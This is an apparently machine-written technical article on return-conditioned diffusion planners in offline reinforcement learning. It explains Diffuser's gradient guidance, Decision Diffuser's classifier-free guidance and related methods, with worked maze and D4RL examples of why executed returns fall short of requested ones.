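# Return-conditioned diffusion planners and why their sampled plans miss the intended return

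## What a diffusion planner is trained to do and what it is asked to do

A diffusion planner is a machine-learning system that decides how to act by generating a whole stretch of future behaviour at once. It is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without further trial and error. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a sample that resembles its training data. In a planner, the sample is a sequence of future states over a fixed number of steps, with or without the actions that lead from one state to the next. This sequence is called a plan.

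Users of a planner usually want behaviour that is both plausible and high in reward, and they can ask for it in several ways. Diffuser, the earliest of these systems, shifts each sampling step toward plans that a learned return model scores higher (gradient guidance). Decision Diffuser gives the desired return to the diffusion model as an input (classifier-free guidance). Diffusion Veteran samples many plans and keeps the best (reranking). With any of these methods, a plan can look right at every step and still earn less than the user asked for, because what training measures differs from what the user wants.

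### Acting from recordings

Reinforcement learning treats acting as a loop. At time step $t$ an agent observes a state $s_t$ (a ball's position and velocity, say), takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and observes the next state. A run of states and actions is a trajectory, written $\tau$. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less:

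$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

In the offline setting, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the agent never gets to try anything out before its training ends. It has only a static dataset, which some behaviour policy produced. That policy may be a person, a hand-written controller, a half-trained program or a mixture, and the learner need not know which. The probability of a trajectory under a policy $\pi$ is

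$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $T$ is the environment's response to an action. An agent can choose $\pi$ but not $T$. Every recorded trajectory is a joint product of the two, which matters as soon as the environment is partly random.

For example, a ball in a maze might have to roll from a start A to a goal G, either through a short corridor in 50 steps or by a detour in 150. The reward is 1 on arrival, which ends the episode, and 0 before that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is about 0.61 for the corridor and 0.22 for the detour. If the training data holds 900 trips by the detour and 100 by the corridor, the average return is 0.26. An offline learner should learn from this data to take the corridor every time.

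To beat 0.26, the learner has to behave differently from the recordings as a whole. Levine and colleagues see this as the central difficulty of the field. The learner must predict what would happen if it acted in ways that are rare or absent in its data, and a network's predictions are not guaranteed to be accurate on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Sometimes no single recording shows the wanted behaviour. If some trips run from A to a junction B and others from B to G, the learner has to join the two to get from A to G. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calls this ability stitching.

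### From noise to a plan

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out a training method for images, which planners have since adopted. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to trajectories to create a planner called Diffuser. A Diffuser plan is a table of numbers with one column per time step, and each column holds a state and an action.

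1. Take a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$ from the dataset.
2. Pick a noise level $i$ at random between 1 and $N$, and draw a table $\epsilon$ of Gaussian noise of the same size as the plan.
3. Mix the two: $\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon$. The number $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest.
4. Give the network $\tau^i$ and $i$, let it predict the noise, and adjust its weights to shrink the squared error.

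The quantity that training minimises is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\rVert^2\,\right],$$

the noise-prediction loss. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels. At the last of them less than one per cent of the original signal's amplitude is left.

The network is trained to predict the noise added to a recorded trajectory. Subtracting the predicted noise from the noisy trajectory gives an estimate of the clean one, so the network learns to restore corrupted trajectories. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimising the error in the predicted noise also minimises the error in the estimated clean sample. When several recorded trajectories could lie under the same noise, the estimate with the lowest squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. The loss doesn't include reward, so in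 the maze each of the 900 detours counts as much as each of the 100 corridor trips.

To generate a plan, the sampler runs the process backwards. It starts from a table of pure noise $\tau^N$ and applies, for $i = N, \dots, 1$,

$$\tau^{i-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\left(\tau^i - \frac{1-\alpha_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\right) + \sigma_i z.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the factor for a single noise level ($\bar\alpha_i$ is the product of all of them up to $i$), and $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the fresh noise $z$. The bracket removes a little of the predicted noise. The last term adds a smaller amount of new noise, except at the final step, where $z$ is zero. Randomness therefore comes from both the starting noise and the fresh noise. Two runs with the same network and current state can produce different plans, one down the corridor and one round the detour. Some faster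 samplers can leave out the fresh noise, in which case the starting noise alone determines which plan is produced.

Janner and colleagues use separate indices for two kinds of time. The superscript $i$ marks diffusion time, which counts denoising steps, and the subscript $t$ marks planning time, which counts moments in the world. Denoising does not advance planning time. The model starts with noise and denoises all the states of the plan together, so later states can influence earlier ones, which cannot happen in a model that predicts one state after another.

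### From a plan to an action

Diffuser acts through a control loop in which it observes the current state, samples a plan, executes the plan's first action, and then observes and plans again. After every denoising step, the sampler overwrites the plan's first state with the observed one so that the plan starts where the agent actually is. Replanning after each action discards most of each plan, but it lets the agent correct itself when the world departs from the plan. It also adds computing time, because each action requires as many passes through the network as there are denoising steps. In their maze tests, however, Janner and colleagues sampled a plan once and followed it to the end.

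Diffuser generates states and actions together. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, the paper behind Decision Diffuser, left the actions out. States are typically continuous, they argue, whereas actions are often discrete. Where the actions are joint torques, they also change abruptly from one step to the next, which makes them hard to model. Their diffusion model plans states only, and a second network, the inverse dynamics model, names the action that leads from the current state to the next planned one:

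$$a_t = f_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The inverse dynamics model learns from the same recordings, because every recorded transition includes the action that led from one state to the next. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025), the study that produced Diffusion Veteran, compared planning states only with planning states and actions together. The two designs performed about equally in simple mazes, but planning states only was clearly better for a walking robot and a robot arm. A weakness of planning states only is that the inverse dynamics model will output an action even when no action leads to the planned next state.

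### Three objectives

It is easy to run together three things that one might want from such a system.

- Low noise-prediction error: on trajectories like the recorded ones, the network identifies the added noise accurately.
- Correct sampling given a return: when the user asks for a return $r$, plans appear as often as they do among the recorded trajectories that earned $r$. In symbols, the sampler draws from $p(\tau \mid R = r) \propto p(\tau)\,p(R = r \mid \tau)$.
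- High executed return: the agent carries out its plans in the real environment and collects a large sum of rewards.

The loss measures only the noise-prediction error. In the maze, a network with the lowest possible error reproduces the recordings, so it sends the ball round the detour nine times in ten and averages 0.26. Further training on the same loss would not raise that average.

Real datasets show the same thing. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) lists the average scores of several recorded datasets on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a reference expert. One set of recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, averages 15.0, so a perfect copy of that behaviour would score about 15. The recordings for a small maze average −12.6, worse than random, even though a competent controller made them, because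 the controller was heading for randomly chosen goals and the score is based on a fixed one.

The way a planner uses its network can matter as much as the network's accuracy. On a set of tasks with a simulated hand, Lu and colleagues changed only the sampling rule, and the average score rose from 60.9 when they executed the first plan sampled to 69.5 when they picked the best of many. Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only to predict what would happen next, inside a conventional planning algorithm, and the combination did no better than random.

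Small errors also grow during execution. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that copies actions one state at a time. Even if every recorded state is labeled with the optimal action, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes grows with the square of the episode's length. If the policy errs on one recorded state in a hundred and an episode lasts 100 steps, the bound is about 100 mistakes, or one for every step. If the policy had trained on the states it visits itself, the bound would be about one mistake. The difference arises because a mistake takes the agent to a state that the recordings do not cover, where its low error rate no longer holds, and more mistakes follow. The theorem does not apply directly to a planner that generates whole trajectories, and Janner and colleagues argue that such a planner avoids the compounding errors of step-by-step prediction. Their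 argument concerns the plan, but the agent still has to execute it and can reach states that the data does not cover.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested whether held-out loss is a useful guide to performance, using 930 trials on a real robot arm with four families of imitation-learning policies, which copy demonstrations without any notion of return. Error on held-out data tracked how much a model had learned, but ranking the models by it gave the wrong order for success on the robot. For the diffusion policies, held-out loss rose from the first checkpoint onwards while the actions they produced got better. Much of the mismatch came from trials in which the policy never started moving, a failure the loss did not detect. Among trials in which the policy did start, held-out action error and success agreed well.

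*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) suggests one reason an average error can mislead. In its experiment, a late checkpoint of a robot policy ran with an early checkpoint's weights for two of the ten denoising calls at a time. Only the swap in the last two calls changed the success rates much. A loss averaged over all noise levels can easily hide a change confined to the lowest ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment used a single pair of checkpoints and again tested a policy rather than a planner.

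Sampling correctly given a return comes much closer to what the user wants. A sampler that did this for a return of 0.61 would choose the corridor every time. An environment without randomness can produce any trajectory drawn exactly from the recorded distribution, and repeating that trajectory's actions from the same start would earn the same return. But planners do not sample exactly. Janner and colleagues call exact sampling from their reward-weighted distribution intractable and use an approximation. Plans can also miss the requested return because no recorded trajectory from the current state earned it, which leaves the network no recorded distribution to match, so it has to extrapolate. Lu and colleagues found that always requesting the highest return in the dataset may produce unrealistic or unstable plans.

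The gap between the return requested and the return earned can open in four places:

- The sampler does not draw from the intended distribution, so that a request for 0.61 still produces detours.
- The plan is infeasible, for instance because it cuts through the wall between the corridor and the detour.
- The recorded return was due to luck, as when a gate in the corridor happened to stand open on all 100 fast trips.
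- The planner turns a sound plan into a poor action, say a push that sends the ball into the corridor wall.

A low score on its own does not reveal which of these happened.

### The D4RL tasks and their scores

Most of the evidence about diffusion planners comes from D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks and recorded datasets that Fu and colleagues published in 2020. Four families of D4RL tasks appear repeatedly in this research.

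| Family | Task | Recordings | Reward | Meaning of a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d) | Make a simulated body run | Programs at various stages of training | Speed, at low energy use | Return of an agent trained by soft actor-critic, a standard trial-and-error method |
| Maze2D | Move a ball to a fixed goal | A controller travelling between random goals | 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | Return of the controller that collected the data |
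| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot to a goal in the same mazes | A trained walker following waypoints | 1 on reaching the goal | Estimated maximum |
| Kitchen | Open a microwave, move a kettle, flip a light switch, slide a cabinet open | Human demonstrations | Share of the four subtasks completed | Estimated maximum |

Dataset names describe the quality of the recordings. In locomotion, "medium" data come from a partially trained program, "medium-replay" data are everything recorded while training that program to that level, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert behaviour in equal parts. In AntMaze, the robot's starting points and goals are random in "diverse" data and hand-picked in "play" data. In Kitchen, some "partial" recordings solve the whole task, but no "mixed" recording does, so a planner trained on "mixed" data has to stitch together pieces of different recordings.

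Raw returns differ enormously between tasks. Soft actor-critic earns about 12,135 on HalfCheetah and 3,234 on Hopper, while an AntMaze episode pays at most 1. Fu and colleagues therefore rescale them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}.$$

The "expert" differs between families, so the same score means different things. An AntMaze score is effectively a percentage success rate, and a Kitchen score of 75 means completing three of four subtasks on average. Maze2D scores can go well past 100 because the reference is a hand-written controller, not the best possible performance, and Diffuser scored between 113.9 and 123.0 there. An average across families mixes these units and is not very informative.

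Scores also depend on the version of the data. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still describe D4RL as the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, but they regenerated its datasets on current software because the original simulation software is no longer maintained. Plain imitation scored 0 on both of the original large AntMaze datasets and scores 20.0 and 16.0 on the new ones. The regenerated ball maze uses different reference returns, so its scores are not comparable with published Maze2D results.

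Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment among the real-world properties that D4RL does not explore in depth. This omission is directly relevant to the gap between requested and earned return, because a planner can do well on all four families without having to tell whether a trajectory's high return came from good actions or luck.

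## Diffuser: steering the sampling with a learned return model

Janner and colleagues built Diffuser to address a problem with an older planning method, in which a network learns to predict how the environment responds to an action and an optimiser then searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. They argue that this rarely works as described, because a powerful optimiser often finds a sequence for which the prediction is badly wrong. Such plans look more like adversarial examples, inputs tuned to fool a network, than like good trajectories. Researchers had coped by using weak optimisers, such as ones that try random action sequences and keep the best.

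Diffuser trains a diffusion model on recorded trajectories and a return model to predict the return of each one. The sampler combines the two models to produce a plan, without a separate optimiser.

### The guided distribution

The derivation uses control as inference, a framework that turns the search for good behaviour into a question of probability: given that a trajectory went well, what was it probably like? Each time step gets a yes-or-no variable $O_t$, which stands for "step $t$ was optimal" and has probability

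$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t)).$$

This is a valid probability only if rewards are at most zero. For plans of fixed length, subtracting a constant from every reward achieves that and leaves the result unchanged. The probability that every step was optimal is the product of these terms, which is the exponential of the summed reward $J(\tau)$. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution Diffuser aims for:

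$$\tilde p(\tau) = p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto p(\tau)\,\exp(J(\tau)).$$

The first factor is the distribution of recorded behaviour, and the second gives more weight to plans with high return. The formula contains no target return, so a user can strengthen or weaken the preference for high return but cannot specify a target return such as 0.61.

To set the strength of the preference, one can multiply $J$ by a number $\beta$ inside the exponential. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the resulting distribution is the one that maximises

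$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[J(\tau)] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, p),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution departs from the data. The guided distribution is therefore a compromise between earning reward and resembling the recordings.

Suppose 90% of recorded routes earn 1 and 10% earn 3. A perfect sampler of the guided distribution takes the better route with probability

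$$\frac{0.1\,e^{3}}{0.1\,e^{3} + 0.9\,e^{1}} \approx 0.45.$$

The sampler's average return is 1.90, well above the recordings' average of 1.2 but below the 3 that was available every time. Doubling the exponent ($\beta = 2$) raises the probability of picking the better route to 86% and the average return to 2.72. The shortfall occurs even without sampling error, infeasible plans or bad luck. It also depends on the units of reward. If the same two routes earn 0.1 and 0.3, the sampler with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one only 12% of the time.

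Raising $\beta$ further would close the gap if the return model were perfect. We can add a third kind of plan to the example, one that cuts through a wall. The diffusion model produces it once in 10,000 samples, and the return model wrongly predicts that it earns 8. It makes up 6% of the guided samples with $\beta = 1$ and 95% with $\beta = 2$. The factor $p(\tau)$ keeps such plans rare only as long as the exponential does not outweigh it. The return model is learned too, so the argument about optimisers also applies to Diffuser.

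### The guided step and the algorithm

Without guidance, each denoising step draws the next, slightly cleaner plan from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma^i$. Guidance should multiply that Gaussian by $\exp(J)$, which has no simple form in general. Janner and colleagues replace $J$ near $\mu$ with a straight-line approximation whose slope is the gradient $\nabla J(\mu)$. A Gaussian times the exponential of a linear function is another Gaussian with the same covariance and a shifted mean. With a guidance scale $w$, the step becomes

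$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu + w\,\Sigma^i\,\nabla J(\mu),\; \Sigma^i\right).$$

The covariance shrinks as denoising proceeds, so a gradient of a given size moves the plan most in the early, noisy steps. The full algorithm follows.

1. Load the trained diffusion model, the return model, the guidance scale and the covariances.
2. Observe the current state $s$ and fill the plan $\tau^N$ with random noise.
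3. For each noise level from $N$ down to 1, run the diffusion model on $\tau^i$ to obtain the mean $\mu$.
4. Compute the gradient of the return model at $\mu$, shift the mean by $w\,\Sigma^i\,\nabla J(\mu)$ and draw $\tau^{i-1}$.
5. Overwrite the first state of $\tau^{i-1}$ with $s$, then continue with the next noise level.
6. After the last level, execute the plan's first action and return to line 2.

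The return model has the same structure as the first half of the diffusion network, plus a final layer that outputs a single number. It learns from noisy copies of the same recordings. Since the diffusion model never receives a reward, a user can swap in a different return model for a new task, or combine several by adding their gradients.

For the locomotion tasks, Janner and colleagues used 32-step plans, 20 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 0.1, whereas the derivation corresponds to a scale of 1. However, the Hopper medium-expert dataset needed a scale of 0.0001, and four-step plans on HalfCheetah needed one around 0.001. The right scale evidently depends on the task and the length of the plan, and the theory does not determine it.

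Generating a new plan from scratch for every action is slow. Janner and colleagues found that the sampler can instead add some noise to the previous plan and denoise it. On Walker2d medium-expert, this cut the number of denoising steps to a tenth with little loss in score.

### Fixing known states

Some tasks specify a goal state instead of a reward. Diffuser handles these by inpainting, a technique in which an image model fills in the missing part of a picture. After every denoising step, the sampler overwrites the plan's last state with the goal, just as it overwrites the first with the current state. The model fills in the states between them. Formally, this replaces $\exp(J)$ with a function that is zero for every plan that violates the constraint.

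Diffuser solved the ball mazes by inpainting, without a return model, so its high Maze2D scores are evidence for inpainting and not for gradient guidance. The constraint fixes only where the ball is at the end of the plan, which is step 384 in the large maze. Reaching the goal early earns more reward, but inpainting doesn't favor plans that do.

Inpainting makes it easy to change the goal. When Janner and colleagues drew a new goal for each episode, the same trained model averaged a score of 129.4 across the three mazes. IQL, the strongest conventional offline method in their comparison, fell from an average of 47.0 with a fixed goal to 16.9.

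Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Maximize Your Diffusion*, re-implemented Diffuser and also trained it directly to fill in masked parts of trajectories (inpainting). They report that this improved both inpainting and overall performance.

### Stitching, and plans that are wrong as a whole

Diffuser's network predicts each part of a plan from nearby time steps, both earlier and later, so a single denoising step can only make neighbouring parts fit together. Over many denoising steps, these adjustments spread along the plan until all of it is coherent. When Janner and colleagues trained a model only on straight-line trajectories, it produced V-shaped plans by joining two recorded lines where they crossed.

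*Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) explains why this works. If every part of a network receives the plan's start and goal during training, the network tends to reproduce whole recorded trajectories and cannot handle new combinations. A network that receives only local neighbourhoods learns to make each state fit its neighbours, with "no preferences regarding the global structure this produces".

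Matching the recordings only over short stretches also allows bad plans. Suppose some recordings run from A to a junction B, others from B to the goal, and others from B to a dead end. Both continuations fit the first piece equally well, so a plan can run smoothly into the dead end and earn nothing. Or suppose a gate opens only if the agent pressed a switch 100 steps earlier, and the recorded state does not include the switch. Every short stretch of a plan that skips the switch and goes through the gate matches some recording, but the agent cannot carry out the plan. Only the return model or a fixed goal can steer sampling toward the better plans, and a return model that covers 32 steps can't do this when the consequences come later.

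The joins can also be faulty. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) describes a method that joins recorded trajectories to make new training data for a planner. In a giant AntMaze, the transitions at the joins often conflicted with the environment's dynamics, and refining them with a diffusion model reduced the error substantially.

### What Diffuser achieved in 2022

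The main test of gradient guidance used nine locomotion datasets. Diffuser averaged 77.5, far above the 51.9 for plain imitation of the data and about level with the good methods of its time. Of these, the conventional offline methods CQL and IQL averaged 77.6 and 77.0, and Trajectory Transformer, which generates trajectories piece by piece, averaged 78.9.

Diffuser's flexibility was more distinctive. Janner and colleagues trained one model on 10,000 demonstrations of a robot arm stacking blocks and used it for three tasks. On a scale where 100 is a perfect stack, it scored 58.7 at building a tall tower without guidance, 45.6 at stacking blocks in a given order and 58.9 at rearranging them. CQL scored 24.4 on the first task and zero on the other two.

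The evidence for the argument about optimisers is less direct. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only for prediction and left the planning to an algorithm called MPPI, performance was at random level. They conclude that Diffuser's strength comes from combining modelling and planning, not from more accurate prediction. But MPPI also averaged only 16.2 in the fixed-goal mazes, where it had the true dynamics and so no model errors to exploit. It can evidently fail for other reasons, such as the difficulty of finding a distant reward by trial and error.

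Huh and Mohapatra's experiments give a rough idea of how much return a planner misses when it is trained only to reproduce data. Their version of Diffuser had no return input and chose actions with a learned value function. Fine-tuning the diffusion model to produce samples with higher reward raised the score from 52.5 to 107.2 on Hopper medium-expert and from 52.9 to 89.5 on Hopper medium. The original Diffuser, guided but not fine-tuned, had scored 103.3 and 74.3 on the corresponding datasets. The implementations differ, but guidance during sampling seems to have produced much of the same gain.

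### Why the gradient is not exact

The guided distribution refers to the return of a finished plan, whereas the sampler needs a gradient while the plan is still noisy. Many different finished plans could lie under the same noise. Lu, Chen and colleagues derive the function whose gradient gives the correct push at noise level $i$:

$$J_i(\tau^i) = \log \mathbb{E}\left[\,e^{\beta J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\,\right],$$

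where the average runs over the clean plans $\tau^0$ that could lie under $\tau^i$. Diffuser trains its return model by ordinary regression on noisy trajectories. The best possible result of that training is the plain average, $\mathbb{E}[J(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i]$, without the exponential and the logarithm.

The two routes show how much this matters. Let $q$ be the probability, given the current noisy plan, that the finished plan will take the better route. With $\beta = 1$, the correct function rises with $q$ at a rate of

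$$\frac{e^2 - 1}{1 + q\,(e^2 - 1)}.$$

The regression model's output rises at a constant rate of 2. At $q = 0.1$ the correct rate is 3.9, so the regression guidance is about half as strong as it should be. At $q = 0.9$ the correct rate is 0.95, so the guidance is about twice as strong as it should be. No single guidance scale can correct both errors.

Other methods train the return model only on clean plans. During sampling, they estimate the clean plan from the noisy one and apply the return model to that estimate. The estimate is an average of possible plans, and the average of a corridor route and a detour may run through the wall between them. The return model's input is then unlike any plan in its training data.

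Lu, Chen and colleagues show that regression approximates the correct gradient well only when little noise is left. In their two-dimensional tests, samples deviated more from the intended distribution as $\beta$ grew. Later work on correcting plans during sampling proved a lower bound on the guidance error.

### Contrastive energy prediction

The remedy that Lu, Chen and colleagues propose, contrastive energy prediction, changes how the guidance network learns. The sampler can stay the same. Each training step takes $K$ clean samples, adds noise of the same level to all of them and asks the network $f_\phi$ to score the noisy versions. The loss compares the network's scores with the returns of the clean samples:

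$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\beta J(\tau_k^0)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta J(\tau_j^0)}} \log \frac{e^{f_\phi(\tau_k^i,\, i)}}{\sum_j e^{f_\phi(\tau_j^i,\, i)}}\right].$$

The first fraction is each sample's share of the total exponentiated return, and the second is the share that the network predicts from the noisy version. Only relative scores matter, because adding a constant to $f_\phi$ doesn't change its gradient. With unlimited data and network capacity, training yields the exact gradient, though the theorem that shows this covers a version with unnormalised return weights. Normalising the weights makes training more stable but introduces a bias that disappears as $K$ grows.

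The experiments used diffusion policies, which generate a single action for the current state instead of a plan. A learned estimate of each action's future return replaced $J$. The policy averaged 68.0 on locomotion and 46.4 on AntMaze with regression guidance, and 86.6 and 78.3 with contrastive guidance.

Exactness may not account for all of these large gains. Lu, Chen and colleagues changed only the training objective for the regression variant, so the other settings may have suited it poorly. They also tuned the guidance scale for the contrastive method. The theorem holds only at a scale of 1, which they used on one of 15 datasets, with scales from 2 to 10 on the others. They suspect that larger scales were needed because the network was not expressive enough to represent a strong preference. A third objective, also exact in theory but numerically unstable, did worse than regression, with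 averages of 58.1 and 24.5.

### Guidance only where the evidence supports it

Even an exact gradient relies on a return estimate that may be wrong outside the data. In *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies*, Sun and Cheng (2026) therefore withhold guidance until enough evidence for it has accumulated. Their method, too, is for policies that generate single actions.

A learned value function first marks the best 20% of recorded actions as "good". One diffusion network with two outputs then learns from the recordings: the first output learns from all actions and the second from the good ones. At each denoising step the outputs propose two means, $\mu_{\text{all}}$ and $\mu_{\text{good}}$. After drawing the next noisy action $a^{i-1}$, the sampler updates a running score,

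$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + \frac{\lVert a^{i-1} - \mu_{\text{all}}\rVert^2 - \lVert a^{i-1} - \mu_{\text{good}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2},$$

which rises when the draw fits the good actions better. While $\ell$ is well below a threshold, the sampler stays close to $\mu_{\text{all}}$. As $\ell$ passes the threshold, a smooth gate opens and moves the mean toward $\mu_{\text{good}}$.

To set the threshold, Sun and Cheng run the sampler several thousand times and choose the value that only a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs exceed. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1% to 20%. The deployed sampler is the same one, so on similar states its score will also exceed the threshold in only about a fraction $\alpha$ of runs, which makes the method cautious by design.

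They compared the gate with ordinary guidance by the gradient of a value function, and with a combination of the two. The table shows raw returns and, in brackets, the percentage of actions that were unusually far from those recorded in similar states.

| Dataset | Gate alone | Value gradient alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 329 (1.8%) | 363 (6.3%) | 366 (6.7%) |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 558 (1.1%) | 598 (13.1%) | 615 (13.9%) |
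| Walker2d medium-replay | 315 (0.4%) | 373 (3.8%) | 375 (3.9%) |
| Hopper medium | 744 (9.2%) | 1,176 (9.3%) | 1,197 (11.3%) |
| HalfCheetah medium | 3,526 (3.6%) | 4,404 (5.1%) | 4,452 (5.0%) |
| Walker2d medium | 568 (10.8%) | 2,282 (5.3%) | 2,448 (4.9%) |

The gate alone got lower returns than the value gradient on all six datasets. It kept actions much closer to the data on the three medium-replay sets, but on Walker2d medium its actions were farther from the data than the value gradient's. Combining the two gave the highest mean return on every dataset, though the lead over the value gradient was always smaller than the spread between runs. The comparison also favored the combination because Sun and Cheng reported the best of 25 settings for it and the best of five for the value gradient. All the Hopper returns are far below the 3,234 of D4RL's reference expert, so the experiment shows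 a trade-off between staying close to the data and getting high returns in fairly weak policies.

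## Decision Diffuser: giving the model the return it should achieve

Diffuser can steer plans toward higher returns but can't target a particular return, and its guidance comes from a separate return model that may be wrong. In Decision Diffuser, which Ajay and colleagues published a few months later, the diffusion model itself learns which trajectories go with which returns and takes the desired return as an input at planning time.

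### The argument against learning values

Most offline methods of the time learned a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Training pulls each estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This target contains the network's own estimates, so an error at one state spreads to the states before it. The maximum also tends to pick whichever action the network overrates most. An agent that can act in the world tries the overrated action, gets a low reward and lowers its estimate, but an offline learner never tries it. Offline methods therefore add devices that hold the agent close to recorded actions. Ajay and colleagues object that these need tuning and make the methods hard to scale.

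Ajay and colleagues propose treating decision-making as conditional generation, in which a model generates a plan from a desired return much as an image generator works from a caption. Every recorded trajectory comes with its return, so the label doesn't have to be estimated, though it reflects luck as well as skill. They claim that this approach avoids both errors in value estimates and distribution shift, the drift toward situations the data does not cover. The second claim seems too strong, because fitting the recordings well keeps plans near the data only if the user asks for something the recordings contain, and their sampling rule is designed to extrapolate.

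### Training with a return that sometimes goes missing

Ajay and colleagues rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1. During training, the network receives a noisy state sequence, the noise level and the trajectory's return $y$. A blank, $\varnothing$, replaces the return in a random 25% of cases. The loss is the usual error in the predicted noise plus the inverse dynamics model's error in predicting the recorded actions. A single network thus learns both the distribution of all recorded trajectories and the distribution of trajectories with a given return.

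Sampling combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i) + \omega\left[\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y, i) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i)\right].$$

This is classifier-free guidance, and $\omega$ is the guidance scale. At $\omega = 0$ the sampler ignores the return, and at $\omega = 1$ it uses only the return-conditioned prediction. Above 1 it exaggerates the difference that the return makes. Control then works as a loop:

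1. Observe the current state and add it to a history of the last 20 states.
2. Fill a plan with noise (100 steps long in the locomotion tasks).
3. At each of 100 noise levels, overwrite the start of the plan with the history, predict the noise with a return of 1 and with the blank, combine the two predictions and denoise.
4. Give the current state and the next planned one to the inverse dynamics model, execute the action it names, and start again with the same requested return of 1.

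On Hopper this took 1.26 seconds per action. Like Diffuser, it can start from the previous plan, which cut the time to 0.48 seconds without loss of performance.

The bracket in the formula is proportional to the gradient of $\log p(y \mid \tau^i)$, with its sign reversed, so it takes the place of a return model's gradient. At a scale of 1, the method also avoids the error in Diffuser's regression-trained guidance, because the network that minimises the loss predicts the right noise for the conditional distribution at every noise level. But Ajay and colleagues found plain conditioning inadequate because, they say, suboptimal trajectories in the data "pollute" the conditional model. They used scales between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on the task.

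### What a scale above 1 is meant to do

The usual justification for a larger scale is that it samples from a sharpened distribution,

$$p_\omega(\tau \mid y) \propto p(\tau)^{1-\omega}\, p(\tau \mid y)^{\omega} \propto p(\tau)\, p(y \mid \tau)^{\omega}.$$

A real network learns the link between return and route imperfectly. Suppose the good route has a probability of 10% without the condition and 60% with it. Its odds rise from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. The sharpened distribution raises that factor to the power $\omega$:

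$$\text{odds} = \tfrac{1}{9} \times 13.5^{\,\omega}.$$

A guidance scale of 1 gives the good route a probability of 60%, a scale of 1.2 gives it 72%, and a scale of 1.8 gives it about 92%.

The exponent amplifies the condition's effect on a plan's probability, which may not track the return the plan would earn. For example, the network might give a plan that cuts through a wall a probability of one in 10,000 without the condition and, by mistake, one in 100 with it. At a scale of 1.8, that plan would make up about 13% of the sharpened distribution. Removing the value function removes one source of overrated plans, but a large scale can still magnify the diffusion model's own mistakes.

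### Why the samples follow a different distribution

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that the sampler does not draw from the sharpened distribution. A correct sampler would use the distribution obtained by sharpening the clean data and then adding noise. Classifier-free guidance sharpens at each noise level, after the noise has blurred both distributions, which gives a different result.

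Their simplest example concerns a single number. Without the condition it follows a Gaussian with variance 2, and with the condition a Gaussian with variance 1, both centred on zero. The sharpened distribution then has variance $2/(\omega+1)$. A guided sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces

$$\frac{2 - 2^{\,2-2\omega}}{2\omega - 1},$$

and one that adds none produces $2^{\,1-\omega}$. All three equal 1 at a scale of 1. At 1.8 they are 0.71, 0.64 and 0.57, so both samplers give too little variety.

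The samples can also end up in the wrong place. In a second example, the data form two well-separated clusters, and the condition selects one. The finished samples are off centre because the clusters merge at high noise levels, which lets guidance take effect. This happens even though sharpening should change almost nothing, since hardly any point in one cluster could belong to the other.

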